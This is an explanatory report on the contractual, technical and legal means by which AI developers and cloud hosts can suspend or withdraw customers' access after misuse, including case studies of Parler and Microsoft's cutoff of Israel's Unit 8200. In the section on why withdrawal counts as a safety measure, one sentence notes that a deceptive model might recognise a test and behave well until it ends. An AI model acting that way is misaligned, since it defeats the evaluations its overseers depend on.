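# Can AI developers withdraw access after misuse? Contracts, hosting and law

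## What does withdrawing access to an AI model involve, and when does it work?

Withdrawing access to an AI model means that its developer or host stops a customer from using it, in part or in full. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish usage policies, which list forbidden uses and are normally part of the contract. Withdrawing access is the most straightforward way to enforce these policies. A company can refuse one kind of request or go as far as taking a model off the market. Its options depend heavily on whose computers the model runs on.

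### The parties and the four delivery routes

The developer trains the model. The host operates the computers the model runs on, and may be the developer, a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or the customer. Sometimes a contractor, called an integrator, builds the model into a larger product, such as a document-search system for a ministry. The integrator often holds the contract with the ministry, so the developer may have signed nothing with the ministry, its final customer.

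A trained model is a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with a usable copy can run it on suitable hardware, so the ways of delivering a model differ mainly in who has that copy.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the weights and sells access through its own website or API (an interface that lets the customer's software send requests and receive answers). Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can log, filter or refuse requests, or cancel the customer's login.

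A developer can also offer its model through a third-party cloud company, which sells it to its own clients alongside storage and computing. The cloud company may then hold the clients' accounts and logs, and what the developer can see or stop depends on their agreement. In *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advised developers to track where each model runs and which partners hold its weights, and to bind those partners to carry out any decision to restrict a model.

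Other customers run the model on their own systems, sometimes on a network cut off from the internet and the supplier. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described controls that a developer might build into such a copy, such as a licence key that expires or training that makes the model perform well only when someone enters a secret key. He thought these methods less secure than their equivalents on a hosted service, and noted that the developer cannot directly watch what the customer does. Some products, such as self-driving cars, have to run the model locally because they cannot count on a good connection.

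Finally, a developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. O'Brien and his co-authors left such models out of their scheme because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". They qualified this in an appendix, noting that large models need a great deal of hardware and that most large-scale use takes place on clusters owned by cloud companies. A cloud company can therefore still refuse to run a published model for a particular client, even though the developer can do nothing.

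### Degrees of withdrawal

The mildest step is to block one type of request. A filter can catch outputs that look like malware or the genome of a virus and let everything else through. A developer can also cap a customer's requests per hour, which limits misuse that depends on volume.

The next option is to disable a feature. The customer keeps the model but loses, for example, the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on data the customer chooses) or connect it to a web browser. Similarly, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli military in 2025 but continued others.

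Closing an account goes further, and can mean either suspension or termination. A suspension stops access temporarily and leaves the contract in force. Termination ends the contract and with it the customer's right to use the service. The most drastic step is to remove the model for everyone, after which the developer may also delete the weights. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues noted that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it, and worried that companies would be more hesitant to withdraw a model once customers had built on it. A recent case is the shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

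Developers can combine these steps. One useful combination reverses the blocklist, so that the company cuts off everyone except a short list of vetted customers, such as emergency services. Attackers may still get in. In one of the report's invented scenarios, attackers have learned to defeat a model's filters. The company considers keeping its vetted customers connected, but removes the model altogether because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

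A narrower step harms fewer innocent users, but it requires the developer to know more precisely who is doing what. No step can undo misuse that has already happened. If a user has obtained the design of a pathogen and shared it, closing the account won't take that design out of circulation, though it may prevent the user from obtaining another.

### Why withdrawal counts as a safety measure

The case for withdrawing access to a model rests on the dangers that developers' tests miss before release. O'Brien and his co-authors gave several reasons to expect such misses. Testing methods are new, and a model has too many possible uses to test them all. Some dangers arise only when a model is combined with other software, or when a malicious person thinks of a use that the testers did not. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

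A released model can become more capable without any change to its weights, because people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on requests after a long period of safe use. Programs that let the model act by itself used to stall a few minutes into each hour. Now they run without interruption, and somebody uses them for a campaign to destabilise a small country. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) makes the same general argument and adds new integrations as a source of risk after release. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

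Shevlane had laid the groundwork with an idea he called structured access. He wrote that the debate about dangerous AI research had until then mostly concerned which models and code to publish. But a model is a tool as well as a piece of information. Nobody can take back information once it is out, and recipients can pass it on, whereas someone who lends a tool can limit its use and withdraw access later. His early example was GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that approved users could reach only through the company's own interfaces.

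His best example of the alternative is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who feared it would produce offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate replies. Users could get no replies unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them the full chatbot. Withholding the code therefore did not separate good uses from bad ones.

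Shevlane himself raised the obvious objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argued that open release leaves each user free to use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. One of the possible benefits of control he listed was denying AI to governments that want it for political repression, but the objection is hardest to dismiss in that case.

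*Deployment corrections* examined how developers can use their control over a model in an emergency. It adapted a procedure from cybersecurity, in which developers prepare, monitor, act, then repair and review. Much of the advice is organisational, such as deciding in advance what triggers a restriction and who may order one. In one scenario, the head of the night team shuts a model down because the chief executive is asleep. The paper also recommended that developers write these steps into their contracts, so that customers agree to them beforehand.

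METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' published policies on severe risks. The developers' promises about models already on the market vary, and Anthropic's have become weaker. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, covered cases where a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could immediately provide. Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses or switching to a less capable model in a particular field. If those fell short, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a weaker one. It also promised to rehearse restricting access in an emergency.

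Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, has no equivalent of the earlier promise to de-deploy. The company commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations: when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, and when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other situations it "would strongly consider pausing". It reasons that if one developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. The same reasoning applies equally to cutting off a customer who can go to a rival. As under the older policy, a designated officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and this review ought to identify any clause that signs away the right to stop.

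OpenAI's commitments are firmer before a model's release than after it. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" danger threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Its newer framework provides for teams that "mitigate and contain" incidents after release, but does not list removing the model as a step. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for detecting dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life, and Google DeepMind (2025) committed to keep reviewing its safeguards after deployment.

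These commitments mostly concern whether a model is safe enough to offer. A developer may be satisfied that it is and still have a customer who uses it for something forbidden.

### Five conditions for an effective withdrawal

Harrow, a hypothetical customer, is a debt-collection firm that uses a model to write fake court letters. The developer can stop this only if five conditions are all met.

The developer has to learn of the misuse before it can withdraw access. If Harrow uses the developer's own service, a filter may flag the forged summonses. If Harrow runs the model on an isolated network, the developer would hear of them from a journalist, if at all. Even on its own service, the developer can miss misuse. O'Brien and his co-authors warned that staff learn to ignore an alarm that is set too sensitively, and that a patient attacker can spread suspicious acts over so long a period that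 nobody connects them. People who reach the model through someone else's application are even harder to identify.

The provider must also have the right to stop service. Harrow's contract may allow suspension for any breach of the usage policy, or it may promise three years of service whatever Harrow does. The second kind of promise is a non-termination clause, which forbids the provider to suspend or end the service even if the customer breaks the rules. A service guarantee, such as a minimum level of uptime, does not forbid a cutoff but can make one expensive. *Deployment corrections* recommended exceptions to such guarantees for extraordinary cases, so that a developer would not feel pressured to restore a dangerous model. The paper left it to lawyers to determine which common contract terms get in the way of a cutoff.

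The developer also needs the means to withdraw access. It can cancel Harrow's login in a minute, but it has no control over a copy of the weights on a server in Harrow's basement. The same is true of a stolen copy.

A developer's willingness to withdraw access is harder to observe from outside. If Harrow brings in a tenth of the developer's revenue, the developer has a strong financial motive to believe that a trainee wrote the letters. A cutoff costs money and may damage the developer's reputation with other customers, who will wonder whether they could be next. It may also lead to a lawsuit. The 2023 report predicted that the pressure not to cut customers off would grow as they came to depend on these models, and that some of it might come from shareholders and even regulators.

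Last, withdrawing access must hinder the misuse. Harrow loses very little if it can switch to a rival developer's model, or to one it has downloaded, the same afternoon. Having to use a worse model or wait a month may be enough to spoil some schemes, but not Harrow's forged letters.

The last two conditions are in tension. If customers can switch easily, the developer gives up revenue and prevents almost no misuse, so it has little reason to act. If they can't switch, the cutoff works, but it may also halt legitimate work, such as at a hospital or a power company. O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers and safety-critical customers agree beforehand on a fallback, such as an older model or human operators. A fallback makes a cutoff easier to order, but it also gives a safety-critical customer that is misusing the model a way to carry on.

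## What do ordinary cloud and AI contracts allow, and what do service guarantees change?

Standard contracts for AI and cloud services give providers a broad right to cut off business customers. The terms of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic differ, but each company may suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy, sometimes before the customer can reply. Bigger customers can negotiate stronger protection. Since 2025, many European governments and companies have also wanted assurance that an American supplier won't stop serving them if the US government orders it to. Most of the resulting promises still let a provider act against misuse, but a few could hinder it.

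### Suspension and termination under standard terms

AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, last revised its customer agreement in June 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business use of its models. OpenAI published a services agreement for business use of its own models in May 2025 and has since replaced it with one dated January 2026. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, the new agreement lists nearly the same grounds for suspension. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud have comparable terms, and their rows in the table describe those terms as they stood in 2025.

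| Provider | Main grounds for suspension | Warning | When a new usage policy takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Material breach, security risk, possible fraud, possible liability | Notice at the moment of suspension | On posting |
| Anthropic | Breach of the usage policy or the law, attack on the service, sharply higher costs, loss of a vendor | Reasonable efforts to notify, not necessarily beforehand | 30 days after posting |
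| OpenAI (May 2025) | Breach of the agreement or policies, legal requirement, security emergency | Reasonable efforts to warn first, unless the matter is urgent | After 30 days' notice if the change is material, but not for orders already signed |
| Microsoft Azure | Breach of the acceptable use policy | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act at once | At renewal |
| Google Cloud | Breach of the usage policy, danger to other customers, legal requirement | 24 hours to correct a policy breach, none in an emergency | 30 days after notice if the change is material |

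Many of these grounds depend on what the provider reasonably believes, so it can act before it has proof. AWS may suspend a customer whose activity "could" expose AWS or anyone else to liability, even if nobody has broken a rule. Its short usage policy, unchanged since July 2021, bans illegal and fraudulent activity, incitement to violence, child sexual exploitation, hacking, spam and violations of other people's rights (AWS, 2021). The forged court letters of Harrow, the imaginary debt collector, would violate the ban on illegal and fraudulent activity.

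OpenAI's emergency clause is similarly broad, covering any use that could reasonably lead to a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement of someone's rights or legal liability. But OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to keep an emergency restriction narrow. If one end user causes the problem, OpenAI can ask the customer to close that user's account, and can close it itself if the customer is slow to act.

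According to its help pages, Google first emails the owner of a flagged project and may suspend the project if the owner doesn't respond in time, but it can suspend a project without warning in a security emergency. The 24-hour deadline also appears in ConductAtlas's copy of the terms for Google Maps Platform, a separate product.

Ending a contract takes longer than suspending service. All five companies generally give a customer in material breach 30 days to fix it before they terminate, but the customer may be suspended for all 30 days. A developer that found Harrow's letters could block the firm the same day and decide whether to terminate the following month. AWS can terminate sooner if the customer cannot fix the breach.

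AWS and Anthropic can also end a contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, so they don't have to argue about whether misuse took place. OpenAI's 2025 agreement contained no such right. A customer with a signed one-year order could expect to keep its contract for the year unless it broke the terms, it became insolvent, or one of a few special cases arose.

A provider that cuts off a customer may still be able to collect the customer's remaining fees. Under the 2025 agreement, if OpenAI terminated a contract for breach, any unpaid part of the customer's minimum spending commitment became due immediately. OpenAI also reserves the right to suspend or cancel a customer's prepaid balance. AWS can choose whether to keep billing a customer during a suspension. A developer that has sold Harrow a year's service in advance therefore has less to lose by enforcing its policy than one that bills Harrow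 monthly.

### Changing the usage policy mid-contract

Developers sometimes discover a dangerous use only after signing up the customer responsible for it. Whether they can then forbid it depends on how soon a new policy binds existing customers.

A new rule at AWS applies as soon as the company posts it, while Anthropic has to wait 30 days unless it is responding to a change in the law. Google revises its rules often. It issued usage policies in October 2025 (Google Cloud, 2025) and February 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026), and has since replaced both. Google Cloud's log of changes to its other terms has four entries between 22 April and 8 June 2026.

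OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave its larger customers more certainty. Policy updates did not apply to order forms that both sides had already signed, unless the law required the change. If OpenAI had signed a two-year order with a debt collector and banned automated debt collection a year later, the ban would not have applied to that customer until the order expired. OpenAI could still have suspended the customer in an emergency, but it would have had to show a credible risk of harm, whereas a new customer doing the same thing would have broken a rule. However, new rules for a newly launched service took effect as soon as the customer used that service. Because models were changing every few months, few customers would have stayed on the old rules for long.

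Microsoft likewise fixes its product terms for the length of a subscription. Customers have good reason to want this, since they may have built a business on a use the policy allowed when they signed.

### The price of a mistaken suspension

A provider that suspends the wrong customer usually owes little. AWS and Anthropic both exclude lost profits and cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. AWS also excludes liability for its services being unavailable, apart from any bill credits it has promised. Anthropic disclaims liability for any consequence of a suspension.

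Anthropic's disclaimer may not cover every suspension. It applies to suspensions on the grounds listed in the contract, and for misuse the contract requires a reasonable belief or determination. A customer could argue that an arbitrary suspension falls outside the clause, though the cap of 12 months' fees would still limit what the customer could recover. OpenAI accepted more risk in 2025, because neither its cap nor its exclusion of lost profits applied to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. AWS makes a similar exception for customers in the European Union.

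Providers can suspend accounts by mistake. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google Cloud incorrectly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, on 19 May 2026. Railway's dashboard and part of its network ran on Google's machines and failed first. Its other systems held stored copies of the network's routes, and when these expired, customers whose software ran elsewhere lost service too. webhosting.today (2026) put the outage at eight hours.

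According to InfoQ (2026), the suspension was part of an automated action against many accounts, and Google did not publicly explain it. Google Cloud says it tries not to disrupt customers' critical work when it responds to abuse. Google aims to answer most appeals within two business days, which was too slow for a case like this.

Any damages Google paid over the episode are not public, but it lost some business. Railway decided to keep Google Cloud only as a backup, and one of Railway's own customers moved to Azure the next day. Automated enforcement can stop an attacker within minutes, but each false alarm gives honest customers a reason to keep a second supplier ready.

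### Models sold through another company's cloud

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the developer may have a right to enforce its usage policy without being able to see who is breaking it. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud bound each customer directly to its usage policy (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic received usage data, such as volume, but not the customer's prompts or the model's answers. A jump from a thousand requests a day to a million would show up in such data, but Harrow's 200 letters a day would not.

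The other large cloud companies similarly separate developers from customers. AWS has said that the companies whose models it sells through Bedrock, its AI service, cannot see customers' prompts. Microsoft has run its own abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure, and has described the Azure service as separate from any that OpenAI operates. The cloud company is therefore usually the first to learn of misuse, and it can suspend the account under its own terms. A developer that hears of the misuse from someone else may have to ask the cloud company to act, unless their agreement, which is normally confidential, gives the developer a stronger right.

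The developer's remaining option is to withdraw its model from the cloud altogether. AWS's terms provide for this by letting it end a customer's agreement immediately if its relationship with a partner whose technology it uses ends. But withdrawing a model from AWS to stop Harrow would also cut off every other customer who uses it there, so the threat is hardly credible against a single offender.

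Anthropic may also suspend its customers if a vendor its service depends on cuts off Anthropic. A customer can then lose its service because of a dispute between Anthropic and a vendor the customer has never dealt with.

If an integrator that uses AWS learns of a violation by one of its own users, it must suspend that user immediately. As written, this rule would require a small contractor to cut off a ministry that provides most of its income.

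### How often developers cut off customers

Developers routinely close accounts, at least when they don't know the account holders. On its transparency page, Anthropic reported banning more than a million accounts in the second half of 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, including some involved in scams, influence campaigns and hacking. Anthropic also described individual cases in its 2025 reports. In one, a criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations. In another, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had about 30 targets, and Anthropic spent ten days investigating and closing the group's accounts as it identified them.

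These figures mostly cover people who opened an account online and had little bargaining power. They do not show how many companies with large signed contracts have lost access, so they offer little evidence about whether a developer would cut off a customer whose loss would seriously hurt its business.

### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

The best-known American test of a cloud company's right to cut off a business came in January 2021. Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on AWS's computers. Three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account the following night. AWS said it had sent Parler more than 100 examples of posts encouraging violence over the preceding weeks, and that Parler had 26,000 reports it had not yet reviewed. Parler sued in federal court in Seattle and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary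 order that would have restored service while the case continued.

Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to cure a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein rejected this argument on 21 January because the contract also allowed AWS to terminate immediately whenever it had grounds to suspend, and Parler had not denied that some of its users' posts broke AWS's policy. Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to destroy a competitor, but the judge found hardly any evidence of this. She took Parler's fears of severe harm seriously, but noted that Parler had admitted money could make up for much of it. She also saw no public interest in making AWS host violent posts.

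The ruling concerned only the injunction and did not finally decide whether AWS had broken the contract. Parler dropped the federal case that March and sued in a state court. Still, the ruling suggests that it is hard to get service back quickly when the contract permits suspension and the customer has clearly breached it. Parler returned with another host about a month after the cutoff.

AWS has since changed the clause Parler lost on. Under the current agreement, AWS can use grounds for suspension to terminate a customer immediately only if the customer cannot fix the problem or has not fixed it within 30 days of being suspended. Parler would therefore have a better case against termination today, though AWS could still suspend it just as quickly.

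### Service-level agreements and bill credits

A service-level agreement, or SLA, is a promise about how reliably a service will run. The usual measure is uptime, the share of a month in which customers can use the service. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a promise of 99.9% uptime allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, and a promise of 99.99% allows about 4.3 minutes.

A provider that misses the target normally gives the customer a credit against a later bill. A common scale is 10% of the monthly charge if uptime falls below 99.9% and 25% if it falls below 99%. Suppose Harrow pays $40,000 a month under that scale and its service stops for three days in a 30-day month. Uptime is 90%, so Harrow would get a $10,000 credit.

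If a developer suspended a customer for forging court letters, the customer would get no service credits, at least under terms like those of AWS, which gives none for any period of suspension. AWS's clause does not distinguish between deserved and mistaken suspensions, although a customer suspended without good grounds could argue that it does not apply.

Even without this exclusion, credits would rarely deter a cutoff. The developer already risks losing $480,000 a year in fees if it cuts Harrow off, and another $10,000 would hardly affect its decision. Providers design credits to compensate customers for technical faults, which are frequent and mostly short. They keep the sums small because they may owe credits to thousands of customers for the same fault.

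### Continuity promises, transition periods and damages

Some contracts also promise that the service will continue. Standard cloud terms contain a weak version of this promise. AWS gives 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function that a customer is using, and Google (2026) makes a similar promise in terms filed for public-sector buyers in Britain. AWS can skip this notice in an emergency or where the law requires a change. These clauses concern the retirement of a product, so they do not protect an individual customer from suspension.

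A negotiated contract can protect the customer much more strongly. Suppose Harrow's contract forbids the developer to suspend service for any reason and removes the usual cap on damages. If a week without the model cost Harrow $1.5 million in missed collections, the developer could face a claim for that amount, which is more than three years' fees. The standard cap would limit the same claim to $480,000. A court might refuse to compensate Harrow for business built on forgery, but the developer would have to persuade it to. The developer would probably wait for better evidence before suspending service, and the letters would keep going out in the meantime.

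A transition period also weakens a cutoff, because the provider keeps serving the customer for a fixed time after termination. The customer keeps paying, so this costs the provider almost nothing, but it can defeat the purpose of the cutoff. At 200 letters a day, Harrow could send another 36,000 forged letters during a 180-day transition. A careful developer would insist on limiting the transition to permitted uses, or on being able to block the offending requests while the rest of the service keeps running.

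Customers do need time to move, however. UKCloud, a British company that hosted systems for public bodies, went into liquidation in October 2022. The British government provided £20 million in working capital to keep it running while customers left, according to Claudia Koon Ghee Wee's opinion article *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review, 2026). They had all moved by February 2023, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services. A few months may therefore be a reasonable transition period for a public body, if somebody can pay for it. Wee argues more broadly that a promise to continue a service does not by itself provide the money, staff and technical access needed to keep that promise.

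### Cutoffs ordered by a foreign government

Two disputes in 2025 made customers outside the United States worry less about their own misuse than about other governments' sanctions.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and the US government applied them to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had switched to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Both statements can be true, since Khan could have lost his mailbox while the court kept its contract, but they leave open whether Microsoft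 or the court made the final decision to disconnect him. That autumn the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German product.

The second dispute began in July 2025, when the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had given no notice, that Nayara had fully paid for the software, and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days and said it was in talks with the EU about keeping them running.

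Khan and Nayara were cut off because of who they were. Nobody had accused either of using Microsoft's products for a forbidden purpose.

Microsoft had announced its European digital commitments on 30 April 2025, shortly before either dispute became public. The company said it would use every legal means available, including going to court, to contest any government order to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe. It promised to make this commitment legally binding by putting it in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. In case it lost in court, Microsoft also planned to arrange for European partners to keep services running, and to store a backup of its code in Switzerland that they could use. These arrangements overlap with sovereign clouds, which are designed to keep operating under local control.

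The commitment covers only government orders, so it does not prevent Microsoft from suspending a European ministry that breaks its usage policy. Its protection against foreign orders is also limited, because Microsoft promised to fight an order but did not promise to disobey one that the courts upheld. It is unclear whether the commitment would have helped Khan or Nayara. The sanctions on Khan targeted one official and did not order Microsoft to stop cloud operations in Europe, while Nayara is an Indian company that lost its service after the EU acted.

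### EU rules on banks and on switching providers

EU law gives some customers protections regardless of what a supplier is willing to promise. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is meant to keep them working when a technology supplier fails or leaves. A financial firm must have tested plans for leaving any supplier that supports a critical or important function. Its contract with that supplier must set notice periods for termination and an adequate transition period, during which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves elsewhere.

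DORA can therefore hinder a cutoff for misuse as well as one ordered by a foreign state, because its transition requirement has no general exception for customers that break the supplier's rules. If a bank used a model both to detect fraud and to profile customers in a forbidden way, the developer might have to keep supplying the model for fraud detection for months after terminating the contract.

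But DORA does not guarantee the bank uninterrupted service regardless of how the bank behaves. Its transition rules cover a firm's exit from a contract, and they leave room for a clause that lets the developer block the forbidden profiling at once. A bank supervisor would probably find that easier to accept than a right to stop the whole service overnight. A DORA clause may also protect the bank less than it appears to against a foreign sanctions order, because a supplier subject to American law could face penalties in the United States for honouring the clause.

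The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud customers generally. It requires providers to remove obstacles to switching and to help customers move to a competitor or to their own systems. A provider may demand no more than two months' notice of a switch. The move should then normally take no more than 30 days, though the provider can extend this to up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until the move is complete, the provider must continue the service under the contract. The Act's definition of a data processing service is broad and probably includes many hosted AI models.

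The customer has to start this process. Suspending Harrow for forgery is not a switch, and the Act does not require advance notice of such a suspension. Harrow might then say it wants to switch and demand service in the meantime, but the provider probably owes only the service due under the contract, which allows suspension for misuse. A customer facing a foreign order would similarly have a right to leave but no guarantee that the service would last until it had left.

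The Act should nonetheless reduce the harm from a cutoff, because a customer that has prepared to switch can recover sooner. Its benefit to AI users is less certain. Wee points out that a customer who exports its data from a proprietary AI service may still lose what the model did with that data, and that a replacement may need testing before use. A hospital, for example, would have to repeat those tests before using a new model on its X-rays.

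## How did Israel's contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon differ on suspension?

Israel's government buys cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Its defence ministry bought Microsoft's services on ordinary commercial terms, and in September 2025 Microsoft relied on those terms to cut off part of its service to a military intelligence unit. Google and Amazon supply the government under a joint contract called Project Nimbus, which reportedly forbids them to do the same. The three companies sell similar services to the same state, so their contracts allow a rare comparison of suspension terms.

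### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. One partner's account, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents the Guardian had obtained.

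According to these sources, the unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to cover the whole population. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate area within Azure. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Three said the army had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several insisted it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

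By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The leaked documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units were Microsoft customers. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist later reported in *Microsoft cuts off Israel’s Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* that the intercepted calls took up about 8,000 terabytes.

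The sources and Microsoft disagree about how much the company knew. One internal document described daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and the unit, and others from 2023 valued the partnership at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the files were, since the unit had told them it was running out of space to store audio. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of the surveillance. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records a few weeks later.

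### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft had already investigated its Israeli business once. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the army's use of Microsoft products rose steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023, a finding repeated in the agency's later story on the cutoff, which SecurityWeek carried. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It described the ministry as a standard commercial customer, bound by its acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds.

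The August article prompted Microsoft to commission a second review from the law firm Covington & Burling. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, sent to employees on 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), said the review relied on the company's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He said Microsoft never opened the ministry's files. Information in the records about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting". Microsoft therefore disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, 50 days after the article appeared.

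Storage records show how much data a customer keeps, but not what the files contain. Microsoft was acting on circumstantial evidence and the journalists' account of the recordings. If its contract had required proof of a breach before suspension, Microsoft would have had to open the files or wait.

Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Privacy probably explains only part of the first review's failure, because that review also examined internal documents and found nothing wrong. By August the reviewers knew which unit, country and kind of files to look for.

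The cutoff was narrow. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and many other military projects on its cloud were unaffected.

### Effect on the surveillance

Unit 8200 had probably moved much of the archive before Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Up to 8,000 terabytes had been stored there, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon's cloud. Amazon has not confirmed this, and says it does not discuss customers without their consent.

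Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week would take a steady rate of more than 100 gigabits a second, which a cloud company would presumably notice. Microsoft could have tried to freeze the data on the day the article appeared, but it would have been acting against a government at war before checking the allegation.

Israeli officials said the cutoff did no harm. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites unnamed military officials who told Israeli media that the unit had expected the move and had backed up its data beforehand. A senior defence source also told The Jerusalem Post that the army's operations were unaffected. These officials had reason to play down the loss. But Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* warned that losing the ability to store the calls could damage Israel's security.

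The original investigation gives the officials some support. One source said that moving the data to Microsoft had cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. If so, the unit had an affordable alternative to Azure, though it would have taken time to build. But this doesn't show how well the unit could search and analyse the calls after it lost Azure's AI services.

In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that Microsoft's restrictions were also complicating the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in the October 2023 attack. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that form part of the evidence. If the restrictions are the obstacle, they have hindered a use of intelligence data that Microsoft never objected to.

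### The 2026 findings and new controls

On 7 May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings. According to EFF, reports that the company had fired the head of its Israeli business followed soon afterwards. In June Microsoft said the investigation was complete. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* confirms that none of the company, its lawyers or their technical consultants looked at the ministry's content. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* noted that the final findings matched the interim ones, and criticised Microsoft for not examining the content and not mentioning the staff departures in Israel.

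Microsoft also announced that it is strengthening its reviews of national-security customers before signing contracts with them, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* adds that the company will periodically check whether customers comply with its usage policy, especially in conflict zones, and will give employees more ways to raise concerns, including anonymous ones.

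These measures partly address a complaint in a shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a religious justice centre in Seattle, that Microsoft's own human-rights checks had missed misuse that journalists found. The channels for employees look the most promising, because insiders and leaked documents exposed the archive. Periodic checks may add less if reviewers still can't open customers' files, because the reviewers would have to rely on the kind of records that showed no misuse in May 2025.

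On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's support for Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work or medical care. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups rely on a whistleblower's internal records, which Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed. The groups say Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication. If they are right, the 2025 cutoff left another disputed military service running in the same country.

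### The Nimbus contract

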